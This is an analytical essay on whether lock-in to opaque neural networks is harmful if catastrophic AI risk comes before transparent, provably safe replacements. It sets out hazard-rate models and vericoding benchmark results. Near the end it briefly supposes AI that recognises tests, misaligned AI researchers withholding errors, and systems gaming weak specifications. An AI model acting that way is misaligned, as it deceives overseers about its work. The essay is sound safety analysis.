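# Does temporary lock-in to opaque AI matter if the dangerous period comes first?

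## Lock-in, rebuilding and the dangerous period

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data and whose inner workings people cannot fully understand. Companies and governments have committed so much money, hardware and skill to neural networks that they may end up in paradigm lock-in, where switching to another approach is too expensive or slow for anyone to do it, even if that approach would be better. Some argue that this would do no lasting harm, because advanced AI could later rebuild the same abilities in a transparent form. Others reply that the gravest danger comes before such rebuilding is possible or complete.

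Rebuilding here means using AI to develop transparent alternatives to the opaque systems already in use. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed doing this with programs that carry mathematical proofs of safety. How soon anyone could do it depends a good deal on what counts as transparent.

### Opaque and transparent systems

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit, or "neuron", takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function to the units that follow. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them slightly, over a vast number of examples, to reduce the error in the output. Engineers can train a network to recognise cats without writing a rule for doing so, and afterwards they have only the weights.

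An AI system is opaque if people cannot reliably explain or predict its behaviour by inspecting its parts, even when none of those parts are secret. A neural network's owner can print every weight and follow every multiplication, but has no description at a level a person can use. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difficulty to the way a network spreads its knowledge over a huge number of connected neurons, which makes it hard to extract anything like readable symbols. The paper contrasts this with symbolic AI, an older approach that uses explicit rules and logic, can show each step of a derivation, and is well suited to formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification).

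A transparent alternative is a comparably competent system whose workings people can inspect or whose key properties they can prove. One kind is a system written in readable code, where an engineer can find the line that sets the interest rate and change it. But a program with many millions of lines may be too large for anyone to understand as a whole, even if each line is readable.

A faithful explanation leaves the network in place and adds an account of what actually causes its behavior. If the explanation is that a lending model refused an applicant because of unpaid debts, deleting those debts from the application should change the decision. A plausible explanation that fails this test may do more harm than no explanation, because people will rely on it.

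A proof of selected properties requires less understanding and more certainty. Engineers might prove that a controller never opens two valves at once, whatever its inputs, without knowing why it opens either. The proof covers only that property, under the stated assumptions, and "never does serious harm" is harder to write in logic than "never opens two valves at once". So two people who agree about every technical forecast can still disagree about when AI will be able to build transparent systems, because one would accept a few proofs and the other wants to read the whole program.

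### How a technology locks in

Economists use the term "path dependence" for the way early choices constrain later ones. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) applied it to sequences of economic change in which remote events, including accidents, strongly influence the outcome. David's example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error from 1867 to stop the typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s, so the layout had no commanding lead, and rival designs were doing away with the typebars that had motivated it. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

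David's explanation centres on touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and learning a layout was worth more to typists if offices used it, which David calls technical interrelatedness. There were also economies of scale, because the overall cost of using a layout fell as more people used it. Finally, the investment in typists' skills was nearly irreversible because retraining was expensive, whereas manufacturers could refit machines cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. AI has plausible counterparts to all of these in chips and software that suit neural networks, tools that improve as more developers share them, and researchers who have spent their careers on one method.

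Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the mechanism a mathematical form. Its engine is increasing returns: each technology improves as it gains adopters. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half lean towards A and half towards B. Suppose that the leaning is worth 2 units to a buyer, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value. A buyer who leans towards B will nevertheless take A once

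0.1 × (number of A adopters − number of B adopters) > 2,

that is, once A leads by more than 20. From then on every newcomer takes A, so the lead can only grow. Until one side crosses its threshold, the lead wanders like a running count of coin tosses. From an even start each technology has an even chance of winning; if luck hands A a lead of ten, its chance rises to about 74 per cent. The general condition, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives it, is that A's lead must exceed (b − a)/s, where b and a are the values that B's natural supporters put on B and A before anyone else has adopted either, and s is the value that each earlier adopter adds.

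Arthur concluded that an economy can lock in to a path that is not necessarily efficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change. But the lock-in in his model is permanent partly because no third technology appears and nobody finds a cheap way to convert A's users. Jensen and colleagues point out that in AI, symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each led the field before something else superseded it. In 2025 they wrote that deep neural networks had been dominant for under 15 years. This history shows that AI paradigms can be replaced, but not how quickly deep neural networks would be, because none of the earlier approaches had anything like the present capital behind it.

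### Three degrees of path dependence

A technology can lock in without anyone having made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that they thought other researchers had conflated. They illustrated the claims with VHS and Betamax, the rival home video formats of the 1970s.

First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice binds later ones. If the two formats were equally good, VHS won by accident and nobody is worse off. In the second-degree form, the chosen path turns out to be worse than another, but nobody could have known it at the time: imagine that Betamax had later proved capable of much better pictures. People may regret such an outcome, but given what they knew they did not choose badly. Third-degree path dependence is avoidable error. A better arrangement was feasible, somebody knew of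 it or could have found out, and people took the worse one anyway. This would describe the video market if most early buyers preferred Betamax and each was unaware that the others did. It would also describe a market in which everybody understands today that switching would repay its cost, and still nobody moves. (The actual history fits none of the stories of an inferior winner, in Liebowitz and Margolis's telling. VHS used a larger cassette and so recorded for longer, which buyers wanted.)

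Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that the avoidable kind is common, and argue this using Arthur's own payoff table. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and becomes the better choice after 30 or 50 adoptions, depending on whether early adopters share in the later gains. In Arthur's account, everyone chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the outcome depends on what the adopters know. If they know the whole table and share in the later gains, they can see that B will prevail and choose it. If nobody knows the table, the lock-in is second-degree at most. An avoidable error requires someone who knows that B is better but cannot profit from knowing it, yet an owner of B would have good reason to subsidise the first users and recover the money later. They treat A and B as rival towns that could each attract 100 firms, and calculate that a monopoly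 landowner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements in the better town, compared with 1,450 in the worse one.

David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected the scheme as of limited use to historians and misleading for economic policy. It is at least useful in the dispute over AI, because it classifies commitments by whether a better alternative was available, and known, when people made them. If no transparent method could have matched neural networks, the commitment to them is first-degree and involves no loss. If one could have but nobody was able to tell, it is second-degree. The commitment was a mistake only if developers passed over a feasible and recognisably better route. A commitment that was reasonable when people made it also becomes an avoidable error if AI later makes switching easy and everyone stays put.

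But the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, that people who know the better path can profit from it, looks weaker here than in the market for video recorders. The owner of a better video format can charge for the better picture, but a company that builds a transparent AI system can't charge the world for preventing a catastrophe, so it may well have no way to profit.

### Eventual arrival and the order of arrival

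The hope that lock-in would be temporary relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease. Bostrom compares this to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours the sand determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. Similarly, funding one line of research over another changes when capabilities arrive, but not which ones humanity eventually obtains.

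Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, no matter how much effort people put in. Or a capability might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do. Either could be true of transparent AI. Perhaps no readable system can match a large neural network, or perhaps developers who already have working opaque systems will never try to build a transparent one.

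The conjecture's condition that development continues matters even more to the dispute than these exceptions, because a catastrophe that killed or permanently disempowered humanity would stop human development efforts. Anyone who cites the conjecture to show that lock-in is harmless therefore assumes that people get through the period before rebuilding, which the other side doubts. Rebuilding also requires using the new capability, and Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. Hospitals, armies and power grids could keep running opaque systems for years after AI became able to build transparent ones.

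Even if most technologies arrive eventually, their order can still matter. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) answers the complaint that steering research is futile by arguing that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. This argument leads to a policy called differential technological development. *Differential technological development*, a summary of Bostrom's writings on the subject, quotes his 2019 version of the policy, which is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies.

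In 2002, Bostrom gave examples of why the order of development matters. He argued that defences against hostile nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers have the means of attack, because proliferation is very hard to reverse. He also wanted superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) to come before advanced nanotechnology, since it could shorten the wait for defences, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. The principle therefore gave him a reason to want superintelligence early, so it does not by itself favour caution about AI. It does not favour speed in general either. The summary quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argues that if the world of 1800 were replaced with the world of 1900, the same things would happen in the long run, but a hundred years sooner. Speeding up every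 branch of AI equally would likewise leave the order unchanged, but speeding up work on transparent systems relative to work on raw capability could change it.

### The dangerous period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, explained its strategy by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future (MIRI 2017). It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to think without haste and decide well about that future. Humanity must first end what MIRI calls the acute risk period, when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full breadth of human intellectual ability) threatens an existential catastrophe and forces people to decide under pressure. As MIRI defines it, ending this period requires somebody to prevent everyone else from causing the catastrophe with an unsafe system, so building one safe system is not enough. MIRI expected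 AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this, so it expected the job to fall to a careful project using a safe AGI with the bare minimum of capability.

In this plan, MIRI wanted developers to have a "white-boxed" understanding of their system while they were building it. They would be able to say what problem each part was working on and how the parts interacted, and to check the assumptions behind their account. That amounts to a faithful explanation of the whole system. MIRI wanted it early because it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI (make them reliably do what people intend) after building them without "long, multi-year delays". MIRI has since concluded that alignment research went far too slowly, and it now argues for an international suspension of frontier AI research.

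A short wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, defines the acute risk period more broadly, as the part of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether by nuclear war or by AGI. Under this definition, the period ends once humanity has spread across the stars so that no single act could kill everyone, and it arguably began with the nuclear arsenals of the twentieth century. It would then be trivially true that the danger comes before any rebuilding of AI, and rebuilding could not end it.

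The dispute about lock-in needs the narrower sense of "dangerous period", which is the time when AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe and adequate protection is not yet in place. An AI system too weak to cause one does not start the period, however poorly people understand the system, and neither does a very capable system with good enough safeguards. The protection need not come from transparency. Close monitoring, or an enforced agreement not to build certain systems, might end the period while the world still relied on neural networks that nobody could understand.

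## A timing model of when temporary lock-in does harm

Suppose that in 2030 AI becomes able to cause an irreversible catastrophe and nobody yet has adequate protection. In 2031 AI becomes able to build transparent systems as competent as the opaque ones, and by 2034 transparent systems have replaced opaque ones in every use where a failure could be catastrophic. The lock-in is temporary, but it lasts four years into the dangerous period. The harm it does depends on how dangerous those years are and how much safer they would have been if AI had developed differently.

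### The dates and the exposure

The start of the dangerous period is the danger date, D. The rebuild date, R, is when AI is first able to build a transparent alternative. The replacement date, S, is when transparent alternatives have displaced opaque systems in the uses that carry the danger. The exposure is the time from D to S, or zero if S comes first:

exposure = max(0, S − D).

In the example this is 2034 − 2030, or four years.

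R does not appear in the formula because opaque systems can stay in use for years after AI becomes able to replace them. People still have to build, test and install the alternatives, then switch off the old systems. If AI does the rebuilding, S cannot come before R, so there will be some exposure if R is later than D. Even if R comes before D, there can still be exposure. With R in 2028, D in 2030 and S in 2032, AI becomes able to replace the systems two years before the danger begins, but the exposure still lasts two years.

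S concerns only the dangerous uses. Opaque networks could go on recognising cats for ever without adding a day to the exposure.

### The cost in survival

How much harm an exposure does depends on the hazard rate, h, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The standard formula for the probability of getting through a period, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use in *Existential Risk and Growth*, is

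survival = exp(−∫h dt).

The integral adds up the hazard over the period. If the hazard is constant, this is the rate multiplied by the time. The expression exp(−x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. The formula uses an exponential because the world faces next month's risk only if it survives this month. In an AI example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe in that year is about 11 per cent.

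The harm from lock-in is the probability of survival on the best attainable alternative path minus the probability of survival on the locked-in path. The alternative has to be attainable because comparing the locked-in path with perfect safety would blame lock-in for risks that people would have faced anyway.

The following cases use invented hazard rates, chosen to show how the arithmetic behaves. The survival figures cover the exposure only.

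| Exposure | Hazard per year, opaque | Hazard per year, alternative | Survival, locked in | Survival, alternative | Cost of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5% | 1% | 81.9% | 96.1% | 14.2 points |
| 6 months | 5% | 1% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 points |
| 4 years | 5% | 4% | 81.9% | 85.2% | 3.3 points |
| None (S before D) | 5% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

For short exposures, the added risk is roughly the difference between the two hazards multiplied by the length of the exposure. A difference of four percentage points a year for four years would add 16 points, which compounding reduces to 14.2. So two people can agree on all the dates and still disagree about the added risk by a factor of four, because one thinks transparent systems would be much safer and the other only slightly safer. The second view is plausible, since a criminal can misuse a program that everyone can read. Some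 researchers also doubt that a safer alternative was available at all, in which case the added risk is zero however long the exposure lasts.

Mistaking R for S can hide most of the harm. In the opening example, counting exposure only until 2031 would give one year of exposure and a harm of 3.9 points instead of 14.2. Replacement would probably be gradual, though. If the hazard fell steadily from 5 to 1 per cent between 2031 and 2034 as people retired the opaque systems, the harm would be 9.1 points. Other protection, such as close monitoring, could also reduce the harm. If monitoring made the remaining opaque systems as safe as the alternative from 2032, the last two years would add nothing, even though the lock-in continued.

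### When the length of the exposure misleads

A constant hazard suits a danger like living beside a volcano, where the risk is about the same every year. The danger from AI may instead be concentrated in one event. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with heart disease. The disease carries a small risk every day, while the operation carries a large risk all at once, which may fall if the patient waits for a better surgeon. In his model, the chance of a disastrous launch likewise falls as safety work advances.

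Suppose a launch has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if the system is opaque and a 5 per cent chance if it is transparent. Lock-in then adds 15 percentage points to the risk if the launch comes before S and nothing if it comes after. Whether the exposure lasts six months or ten years makes no difference to these figures, but its length does matter if nobody knows when the launch will come. If the launch is equally likely at any time in the ten years after D, a four-year exposure has a 40 per cent chance of including it, which raises the expected risk by 6 points. Bostrom also accepts that there may be no distinct launch, only a series of advances and deployments, though he expects the same trade-offs to apply.

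The opposite possibility is that no single event matters much. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts sudden catastrophes with smaller harms that accumulate gradually. None of these harms looks existential on its own, but together they eventually pass a critical threshold. Then the hazard in the fourth year depends on the damage done in the first three, and replacing the opaque systems at S would not by itself repair that damage.

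Calendar time may also be the wrong unit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once, and the total hazard is

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and dA/dt is the speed of progress there. Crossing a dangerous range of technology twice as fast halves the risk of crossing it. They call this state risk, because it comes from being in a dangerous state. They also consider transition risk, which comes from developing each new technology. If every development carries a fixed risk, as in Russian roulette, then the total depends on how many developments take place and not on how quickly they follow one another.

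Gan's scenario for AI includes both kinds of risk. Running a model of a given capability adds some hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds some for every unit of capability gained. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at virtually everything, and the probability of catastrophe over that time is 75 per cent. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, so the chance of catastrophe is 29 per cent in the first 15 months and, if the world survives those, 65 per cent in the last three. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes how the hazard is spread over time, so none of these figures is a measurement. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of only 5 to 10 per cent. Even if the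 scenario's total is far too high, most of the hazard could still come near the end, in which case a short exposure late in the process would be worse than a much longer one at the start.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress usually lowers long-run state risk, but only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, so hurrying through the exposure does not always help. In their counterexample, the hazard is the product of a technology level that grows as (1 + t)^k and a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^−2 on its own schedule. If k is below 1, the total hazard is finite and the world may survive. If faster progress pushes k above 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The replacement of opaque systems could also follow its own schedule, if research speeds up and replacement does not.

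The table also uses a single hazard rate for the whole world, although several developers contribute to it. Suppose five developers each contribute 1 per cent a year, and four of them switch to transparent systems, which cuts their contributions to 0.2 per cent each. The total falls from 5 to 1.8 per cent, and more than half of what is left comes from the developer who did not switch. For the whole world, S is the date when the last dangerous developer switches.

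One developer's caution can raise the total risk of catastrophe. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a leading country and a rival that is six months behind, races at full speed and gets half as much safety from the same research. Two rules in the model, a monthly ceiling on risk and a requirement to do AI research with older models, lower the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raise the probability for the world. Both slow the leader late in the process, which gives the less careful rival time to catch up when AI is already very capable.

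Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, describes a similar incentive problem. A government that fears nuclear war is more likely to be destroyed than humanity is to go extinct, so it may take a bigger risk on AI than would be best for humanity. Publishing a safety technique could then increase the danger if it lowers the risk enough for that government to deploy AI, but not enough for deployment to be best for humanity. A method that made AI partly transparent might do this by leading a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

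### Why a temporary cause can have a permanent effect

A bad keyboard layout wastes typists' time only until somebody replaces it, but an existential catastrophe during the exposure would do permanent harm. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives three reasons why existential catastrophes let present actions affect the distant future: they could happen in our own time, they would rule out any later recovery, and people could prevent them by acting together. The second reason is the important one here, because replacing the opaque systems at S lowers the hazard only from then on and can't help a world where the catastrophe has already happened.

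After S, both paths use transparent systems and face the same hazard, so their survival probabilities fall in the same proportion. In the four-year case, the survival formula gives probabilities at S of 81.9 per cent with the exposure and 96.1 per cent without it. At every later date, a world that went through the exposure is therefore about 15 per cent less likely to have survived than one that avoided it.

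The gap in percentage points would shrink, though, from 14.2 to 5.2 if the hazard remained at 1 per cent a year for a century after S. This is because both worlds would have become likely to fail for other reasons, not because anything had repaired the damage. The exposure makes a large difference to the distant future only if the hazard keeps falling after S until it is very low.

### The time of perils and its critics

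The idea that it will fall so far is the time-of-perils hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the present period. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on the drop, starting from a simple model by Ord. If every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r, then the expected value of the future is

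v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. In the four-year case, the 14.2 percentage-point drop in the chance of survival is therefore equivalent to losing about 57 years if later risk stays at 20 per cent per century, and about 14,000 years if it falls to 0.1 per cent.

Thorstad argues that preventing catastrophes this century has enormous value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and might do better to enjoy the time he has. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20 per cent per century during the perilous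 period. If that period lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.1 per cent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If later risk is 1 per cent, it is worth 1.6. For opaque AI, the first condition looks easier to meet than the second because the exposure might last only a few years, although other dangers could prolong the perilous period.

Thorstad's basic objection to the hypothesis is that people who think risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that they do not explain how this would reduce the risk by as much as the hypothesis requires. His example is greater international unity. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people merged into one body that cared about everybody, the number of people it acted for would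 grow only twentyfold, which he considers far too little.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society adopts risky technologies because it badly needs what they produce. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. Long-run survival is possible only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer. In their simulation, which sets today's hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year, the hazard begins to fall in roughly 25 years and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent.

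Thorstad considers an earlier version of this argument one of the best for the hypothesis, but has two main doubts. The earlier model made consumption the source of the risk, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered diseases blame technology. Real societies also may not choose the best policy, because safety benefits every country and each would rather leave the cost to the others. The newer model ties the hazard to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism of the earlier draft. They agree that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusion about faster growth. The model's speed is also a problem when applying it to lock-in. The simulated economy grows at 2 per cent a year, so willingness to pay for safety would hardly change during a four-year exposure.

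A third argument is that AI will end the perils. Thorstad sets it aside as too large for his paper, but Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, divides a strong version of it into 18 premises and finds all of them controversial to some degree. Even AI that reliably did what people intended might be unable to remove other existential risks, or might speed up bioengineering so much that no one could manage its dangers. Bernard thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability. But this argument aims to show that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable, so some of its premises concern the lives of future animals and the right theory of ethics. Lock-in can do lasting harm even if most of those premises are false, as long as opaque systems are more dangerous than the alternative and the risk that remains after S is small.

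Someone who rejects the time-of-perils hypothesis still has a reason to care about the exposure. If the catastrophe killed everyone, an extra 14.2 per cent chance of it within four years would mean more than a billion additional expected deaths among people alive at the time.

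## The case that later AI can undo the lock-in

Optimists about lock-in expect people to use neural networks to discover how to do things, then set the networks aside. On this view, the money going into opaque systems pays for the machines that will build transparent AI, and refusing to build those machines might only delay the switch. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Provably safe systems*, and call their approach the only path to AGI that people can control.

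### From a trained network to proved software

The route starts with an ordinary neural network because networks are good at learning. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so a training program can calculate which small adjustments will reduce the error. Someone searching for a conventional program to do the same job can't calculate improvements this way, since changing one character usually breaks the program. Tegmark and Omohundro write, "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." In their view, a finished network is one of many ways to run an algorithm on parallel hardware, and conventional software could run the same algorithm about as efficiently.

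The next step is to extract what the network has learned. A capable network might write it down itself, as a person who has learned how objects fall can put the rule into an equation. Otherwise, a second AI could study the first one's weights and activity and work out its algorithm. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by examining their internal workings. Its researchers have a big advantage over brain scientists because they can record every neuron and read every connection.

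Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, described a small example of the whole sequence. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automatic procedure then extracted the learned algorithm as Python code, which adds digit by digit and carries when needed. They moved the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it correctly adds any numbers, including those outside the training set. People already knew how to add, and a large language model is a much harder target. But Tegmark expects most of its trillion or so parameters to store facts, which engineers could move into a database, leaving a far smaller set of algorithms to verify.

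Once the algorithm has been extracted, people write a formal specification, a precise statement in logic of what the software must do. AI can help, but Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step. AI then writes the code together with a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof. Only the software goes into use. Tegmark and Omohundro also want a worldwide standard for hardware that refuses to run any program without a valid proof. They would begin with nuclear weapons, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and the chips that run advanced AI.

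They expect AI to become good at the proofs because proving is a search problem, and AI has already done well at other enormous searches, such as those in chess and Go. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so splitting a proof into separate, shorter ones makes the search much smaller. A proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices has 2^40 candidates, about 1.1 trillion, while two separate proofs of 20 choices each have 2^20 + 2^20, about 2.1 million.

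They insist on proof because a computer has only finitely many states. If a safety property holds in all of them, a proof exists in principle, and if it fails in even one, a clever enough adversary may find the exception. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system could therefore be safe even if nobody could ever write out the proof, so the argument doesn't show that theirs is the only path.

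### Does the extractable share grow?

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that it can export as code grows with its intelligence. He points out that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. An AI close to superintelligence should then be very good at analysing what it knows and turning it into software that people can verify. If knowledge instead got harder to extract as networks became more capable, people would lose this way out of the lock-in just when they needed it.

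The comparison between cats and people is suggestive but weak evidence. People may be better at explaining themselves because they have language, and they can still explain only a modest share of what they do. A proof could confirm that the extracted software met its specification, but engineers would have to run it against the original network to see what was missing.

Even if the conjecture is right, the amount of knowledge locked inside networks could grow. Suppose one network has 100 units of knowledge and can export 20 per cent of them to software, while its successor has 1,000 units and can export 60 per cent. The exported share triples, but the knowledge still locked in rises from 80 units to 400. The new software would have six times as much knowledge as the old network, but only 60 per cent as much as the new one. That might be fine for a power grid, which needs a controller that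 is good enough, but it might not satisfy an army whose opponent uses the new network.

### How often AI can write code with proofs

In the same talk, Tegmark reported how well AI already does at writing the code and the proof, which he calls vericoding. The success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of these figures. On most tasks, each model had five attempts. The rates are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved, and no single model did as well.

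| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 2,166 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark also said that the success rate on an easier task, proving that existing code is correct, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The first figure is for one model and the second is for several combined. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent, still a large improvement.

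Most of the vericoding tasks were small enough to solve in under 100 lines, and the models did worse as their solutions got longer. In a sample of successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues read, about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the proof was valid but established something other than what the task's author intended.

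Results from 2026 are much better. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the nine models of 2025 together solved 25.4 per cent. *P³* (2026) reports 68.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 alone, and 74.6 per cent when it planned the program and the proof together. On CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, the nine models together solved 8.1 per cent. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the best agent wrote code and proved it correct for 92.3 per cent of the specifications that the researchers considered sound. The 2026 agents could search libraries and test their proofs as they went, so better models account for only part of the difference. Training on the task also helps. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded fairly small models for satisfying a verifier and raised their success on unfamiliar Dafny programs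 from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent.

Whole software projects are harder to write and prove correct than single functions. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents 43 projects, each with several modules, and 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, finished 27 projects, and ten were not finished by any agent. The best agent proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications, but the rest tended to depend on facts about the whole project that it never found. Its median project had 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof.

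Models released since then do very well when somebody else has written the code. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on 100 properties of existing Lean projects. Without special tools, the agents proved 93 to 100 of them, or 82 to 89 under a stricter rule about what a proof may assume. The large machine-checked proofs of 2026 also suggest that length is becoming less of an obstacle.

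The Vero experiment also bears on the claim that proved software need not be less efficient. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original. Five cases is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the software that is easiest to verify is often not the fastest.

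All these tests start from a specification that somebody has already written rather than from a trained network. They are therefore evidence about the last steps of Tegmark and Omohundro's route, but not about extraction. An AI could pass all of them without being able to explain how a language model translates a sentence.

### Aligning only the next researcher

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then ran OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a more general way for AI to help with its own opacity. He argued that people only need to align a system that is good enough at alignment research to find better methods than theirs, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. That system can help align a more capable successor, which can do the same for the next one. OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever,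 to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on a very large scale. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, but people still make the argument.

Using later AI to undo the lock-in is appealing because the first step requires only a system about as good as a human researcher, not a near-superintelligence. Such a system could improve interpretability, look for transparent designs, or find that another kind of safeguard works better. Leike's main reason for optimism is that judging research is easier than doing it, so people could supervise a system whose work they couldn't have produced.

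A short program can check a proof, but a new training method is harder to check. A reviewer can confirm that the method made today's models more honest, but has to guess whether it will work on a model clever enough to recognise the test. A mistake could then pass from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation had a 98 per cent chance of aligning the next, and nobody caught any errors, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 82 per cent. The assumption that nobody catches errors may be too pessimistic, since more capable AI researchers should be better at finding their predecessors' mistakes, although a misaligned one might choose not to report them.

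### Can an untrusted builder make a trusted product?

Both proposals depend on work by systems that people don't fully trust. This need not matter for proofs, at least, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every line regardless of who wrote it. That is why Tegmark and Omohundro let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. A checker for Metamath, a simple formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, so a person can read all of it even if the proof is far too long for anyone to follow.

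Dafny, where the models had their 82 per cent success rate, turns a program into a set of logical statements to prove and passes them to an automatic solver, a large piece of software that the user also has to trust. Lean is closer to what Tegmark describes, because a relatively small program, the kernel, checks every proof, but the models of 2025 did worst in Lean.

#### Gaps in the specification

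Even with a perfect checker, the specification could be wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order, but not that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. A careless programmer would hardly ever write that program by accident, but a system optimized to pass the check may well find it.

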